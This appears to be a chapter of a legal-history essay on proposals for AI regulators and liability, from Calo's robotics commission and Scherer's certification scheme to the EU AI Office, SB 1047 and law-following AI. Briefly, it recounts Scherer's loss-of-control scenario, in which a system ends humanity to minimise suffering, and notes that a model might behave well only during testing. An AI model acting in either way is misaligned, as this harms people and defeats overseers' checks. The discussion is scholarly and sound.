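The idea of a specialist regulator has a longer history in robot law. Ryan Calo proposed one for the United States in Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). The paper opens with Toyota drivers' complaints that their cars accelerated by themselves. The federal road safety agency lacked the expertise to tell whether software was to blame and had to ask NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. Nevada had a similar problem when it passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition covered any use of AI in place of a human driver, which included crash-avoidance systems already on sale, and the state had to repeal it.

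Calo wanted a small commission of engineers and lawyers that would fund research, bring together industry and government, and advise courts, legislators and other agencies. It would make no rules at first. Calo thought general enforcement powers would be "highly undesirable" so early in the technology's development, but wanted to establish the core of an agency that could regulate robotics later if necessary.

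A 2016 post on the law blog Balkinization expressed hope that the proposal would get further than earlier proposals for a federal commission on search engines. The libertarian magazine Reason was sceptical, and its *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* cited the history of other agencies against Calo's assurance that this one would only advise. Calo had partly invited that objection by describing how the Federal Radio Commission of the 1920s grew into today's powerful communications regulator. Scholars in the field continued to discuss the subject, and the 2016 We Robot programme included a paper by Aaron Mannes on institutions for governing robots.

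*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed a stronger agency that would judge whether systems were safe, while legislators set the goals and courts decided who pays. Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, based this division on a comparison of what each institution does well. Courts are good at establishing what happened in one accident, but they act only after someone has been hurt, and they hear from experts the parties choose. An agency can employ its own specialists and act in advance.

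The agency would not ban anything. A developer could submit a system for certification with its complete source code and test results, and the agency's staff would run further tests. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. Liability for an uncertified system would be strict, and the victim could recover the whole loss from any company involved in developing, selling or operating it.

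In the care robot example, the patient who was dropped had losses of €80,000. If the robot had no certificate, she could claim the full sum from the manufacturer, the seller or the care home, which would then have to divide the bill among themselves. If the robot was certified, she would first have to prove that somebody was negligent, which is difficult when a robot has changed its own behaviour. Scherer's agency would pay a successful claimant from a fund if all the companies responsible were insolvent, but it would pay nothing to a victim who could not prove negligence. Certification moves some of the cost of accidents from developers to victims, in exchange for safety checks that should make accidents rarer.

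Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms*, named after the American agency that approves medicines, went further. It proposed barring developers from selling certain new algorithms without a regulator's approval. Scherer had considered this model and thought it might hold back innovation, but conceded that it might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

### From the requested EU agency to the AI Office

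In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating an agency that was much closer to Calo's commission than to Scherer's or Tutt's agency. It would have given public bodies technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, monitored uses of robots and recommended rules, and it might also have run the register of advanced robots. Parliament did not ask for it to have the power to approve or ban machines.

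Erica Palmerini, who had advised the committee behind the resolution, wrote later that year that the request "echoes" Calo's proposal for an American robotics commission. She was well placed to notice a borrowing, but "echoes" means only that the two were similar. The resolution does not cite Calo, and members could have copied the EU's existing specialist agencies for aviation and medicines. Palmerini also warned that the industry might come to control such an agency, and that its work would overlap with that of existing bodies because robots are so varied.

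The EU did not create that agency. In January 2024 the Commission set up the AI Office as part of its own staff. Parliament had requested a specialist AI body in its 2017 resolution and asked for an independent AI office in its 2023 negotiating position, so some indirect influence from the resolution is plausible. But the office's strongest powers concern general-purpose models, which hardly anyone had in mind in 2017.

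| Body | Main powers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calo's robotics commission (2014) | Advises, funds research, brings parties together | Never created |
| Scherer's agency (2016) | Tests and certifies AI; a certificate reduces liability | Never created |
| Tutt's agency | Approves certain algorithms before sale | Never created |
| EU agency requested in 2017 | Gives expertise, monitors, recommends rules | Never created |
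| British and American AI safety institutes (2023) | Test models, mainly by agreement with developers; do research and advise | Operating under new names |
| EU AI Office (2024) | Demands documents and evaluates models; the Commission can order a recall or impose fines | Operating, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The safety institutes come closest to what Calo described, since they gather technical experts inside government and normally cannot stop a model's release. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Calo named in 2014 as a possible home for this expertise before arguing for a new body. But Britain's government founded the first institute after setting up a task force on advanced models, and described the institute's purpose in terms of AI safety. There is no public evidence that Calo's proposal influenced it.

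Nobody has adopted Scherer's proposal to offer lighter liability in exchange for certification. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have offered something similar, with private certifiers instead of an agency, but it stalled. New York's RAISE Act creates an office for advanced AI inside the state's financial regulator, which again suggests that legislators looked to finance before robot law. Academic proposals continue, including a forthcoming article by the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, "The Artificial Intelligence Commission".

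Scherer's earlier proposal for a computing threshold resembles the thresholds in current rules, but it had a different purpose. The agency he proposed could have forbidden developers to run tests on computers above "a certain threshold of computational power", so that an experimental system could not do harm outside the laboratory. The AI Act and the American laws use a computing threshold to decide which models need the strictest rules. Scherer expected regulators to struggle to find AI developers, because anyone with a laptop could contribute to a project from a garage. Today the most capable models need enormous data centres, which makes their developers easy to identify. His worry still applies after a company has released a model openly, because anyone can then download and alter it.

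### Why early robot law said little about catastrophe

Scherer was unusual among lawyers in taking the possibility of catastrophe seriously. He distinguished a loss of "local control", when the people responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of "general control", when no human can. Losing general control need not be dangerous if the system's goals match the public's, but he thought this would be hard to achieve. In an example he borrowed from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a system told to minimise human suffering might end the human race as the surest way to do so, because people suffer even in paradise. It might do this even if it knew that its designers had not intended it.

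In this part of the article, Scherer cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, alongside works by Calo, David Vladeck and Jack Balkin. He also thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who had run that institute, and Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, for comments on drafts. The documented influence here is of AI safety ideas on legal scholarship, rather than the reverse.

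Most scholars in the field worked on machines that already existed or soon would. Calo based his argument for a commission on cars, drones, surgical robots, trading programs and radios that choose their own frequency. RoboLaw likewise kept to technology that its own engineers knew. Liability law also drew attention to ordinary accidents, because it requires an injured person who can sue and a defendant who can pay, and the worst disasters might leave neither.

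Some leading figures also thought that talk of catastrophe did harm. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Their view was influential because they had helped to organise White House workshops on AI that summer. The following year, Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* put justice and equity first among the questions for policymakers and rejected warnings of an AI apocalypse. According to The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win*, Calo found nothing in the literature to suggest that AI could model even "the intelligence of a lower mammal in full".

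That assessment of the technology no longer holds, now that general-purpose models do skilled intellectual work across many fields, but the argument about priorities does not depend on it. In a later opinion piece in Undark magazine, Calo still called the danger of annihilation speculative, and added that talk of it raises the status of the people closest to AI and suggests rules that would suit them. That suspicion is reasonable for laws that build on companies' own policies, but it does little to settle whether the danger is real.

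Baum (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that the two camps did not need to compete, because present and future risks overlap and some measures help with both. One such measure was to change AI researchers' norms so that they cared less about technology for its own sake. Some funding also went from one camp to the other. Peter Asaro, a regular at We Robot, began a three-year project on policy for AI and robots in about 2016 with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

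Members of the European Parliament showed the same hesitation over the 2017 resolution when they cut the draft's warning about human survival. CNN (2016) had reported that warning but focused mainly on whether robots would pay taxes. Parliament's record of amendments shows that Angel Dzhambazki wanted to keep the warning but make it depend on whether anyone "closely monitored" the technology. On this subject, the final text has only one recital about AI surpassing human intellect and a request for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". The preamble of the 2024 AI Act, by contrast, refers to problems of control and of alignment with human intent. The technology and the political debate had changed considerably in the seven years between the two texts.

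### Liability for disasters

Liability returned to the debate with SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most expensive models. Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Chun and colleagues count ten major revisions. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement much like the kill switch in Parliament's licence for robot designers. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. An early version would also have created a new regulator, but legislators removed that provision in August.

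Critics objected to holding developers responsible for what strangers do with a model, especially one that anyone can modify. Calo had earlier proposed protecting the makers of open robots from liability because of the same concern. But a single modified model might help attackers anywhere, while a modified household robot can injure only a limited number of people, so immunity is harder to justify for a model that its developer knows to be dangerous.

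Other critics, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, wanted the law to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Andrea Bertolini and Palmerini had given the European Parliament nearly the same advice about robots ten years earlier. Nothing suggests that anyone in Sacramento had read it, and the argument is obvious to anyone who dislikes rules on a general technology. SB 53, which became law in 2025, dropped the duty of care and kept to transparency requirements.

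Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, developed the case for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No court can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages. American courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had risked a much larger one.

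Suppose that releasing a model with a certain flaw carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion and a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident costing $1 million. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, but the developer could never pay $10 trillion, so it has little reason to take that expected cost into account. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, the developer would face an expected $100 million in punitive damages and would gain by spending up to that amount to remove the flaw.

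A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by factors of thousands. The award in this example is ten thousand times the actual loss, while the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the loss are constitutional. That limit is not absolute, because courts may also consider potential harm, but Weil's largest awards would probably require legislation. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Karnow's 1996 registry had used premiums in much the same way, but Weil's central argument comes from AI safety and the economic analysis of punitive damages, and does not depend on the earlier work on robots.

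### Agents that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for law-following AI also began within AI safety, with a series of posts in 2022 on a forum for alignment researchers. The full article, which O'Keefe published with three colleagues in 2025, argues that AI agents could weaken the law's control over crime. A corrupt official who wants to spy on opponents needs helpers, and some will refuse or talk because they fear prison. An AI agent that simply obeys has no such fear, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider built-in refusal of illegal orders most urgent for agents that work for governments.

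Robot law had already discussed whether designers could build legal rules into machines. The 2017 resolution stated that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics "cannot be converted into machine code". Palmerini replied that this was not completely true, since machine ethics researchers were studying how to do something similar, but recorded two objections: people may lose the habit of moral choice if technology makes disobedience impossible, and code is too rigid for law, which needs interpretation. The second objection has become weaker, because a language model can read a statute written in ordinary words and apply it to a case that nobody foresaw. But the model can also misread the statute, or behave well only during testing, so building legal rules into machines depends on technical progress that lawyers cannot make themselves.

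*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents under the AI Act. It opens with an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's offices gave away a games console, ordered live fish and lost over $1,000.

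Such an agent is an AI system under the Act, but it is high-risk only if it falls into one of the listed uses or products. Even for high-risk agents, Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's requirements a poor fit. The requirements are based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that a person decides what to do with its output, whereas companies buy agents so that nobody has to supervise each step. Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay action against an agent that is already doing harm. Gardhouse and colleagues rate the code of practice more highly on deliberate misuse, because it requires far more prevention than the Act.

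Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a problem of "many hands". One company trains the model, a second builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each depends on information that the others hold. Calo and Balkin had both made similar points about robots. A single footnote in the paper by Gardhouse and colleagues lists studies of agents from before large language models, including books by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, Ryan Abbott and Simon Chesterman and articles by Scherer and Ignacio Cofone. Their analysis of the Act relies mainly on newer work, some of it by the same scholars. Balkin, for example, wrote with Ian Ayres in 2024 that AI programs are best understood as risky agents without intentions, and that the law should judge them by objective standards and hold the humans who use them responsible.
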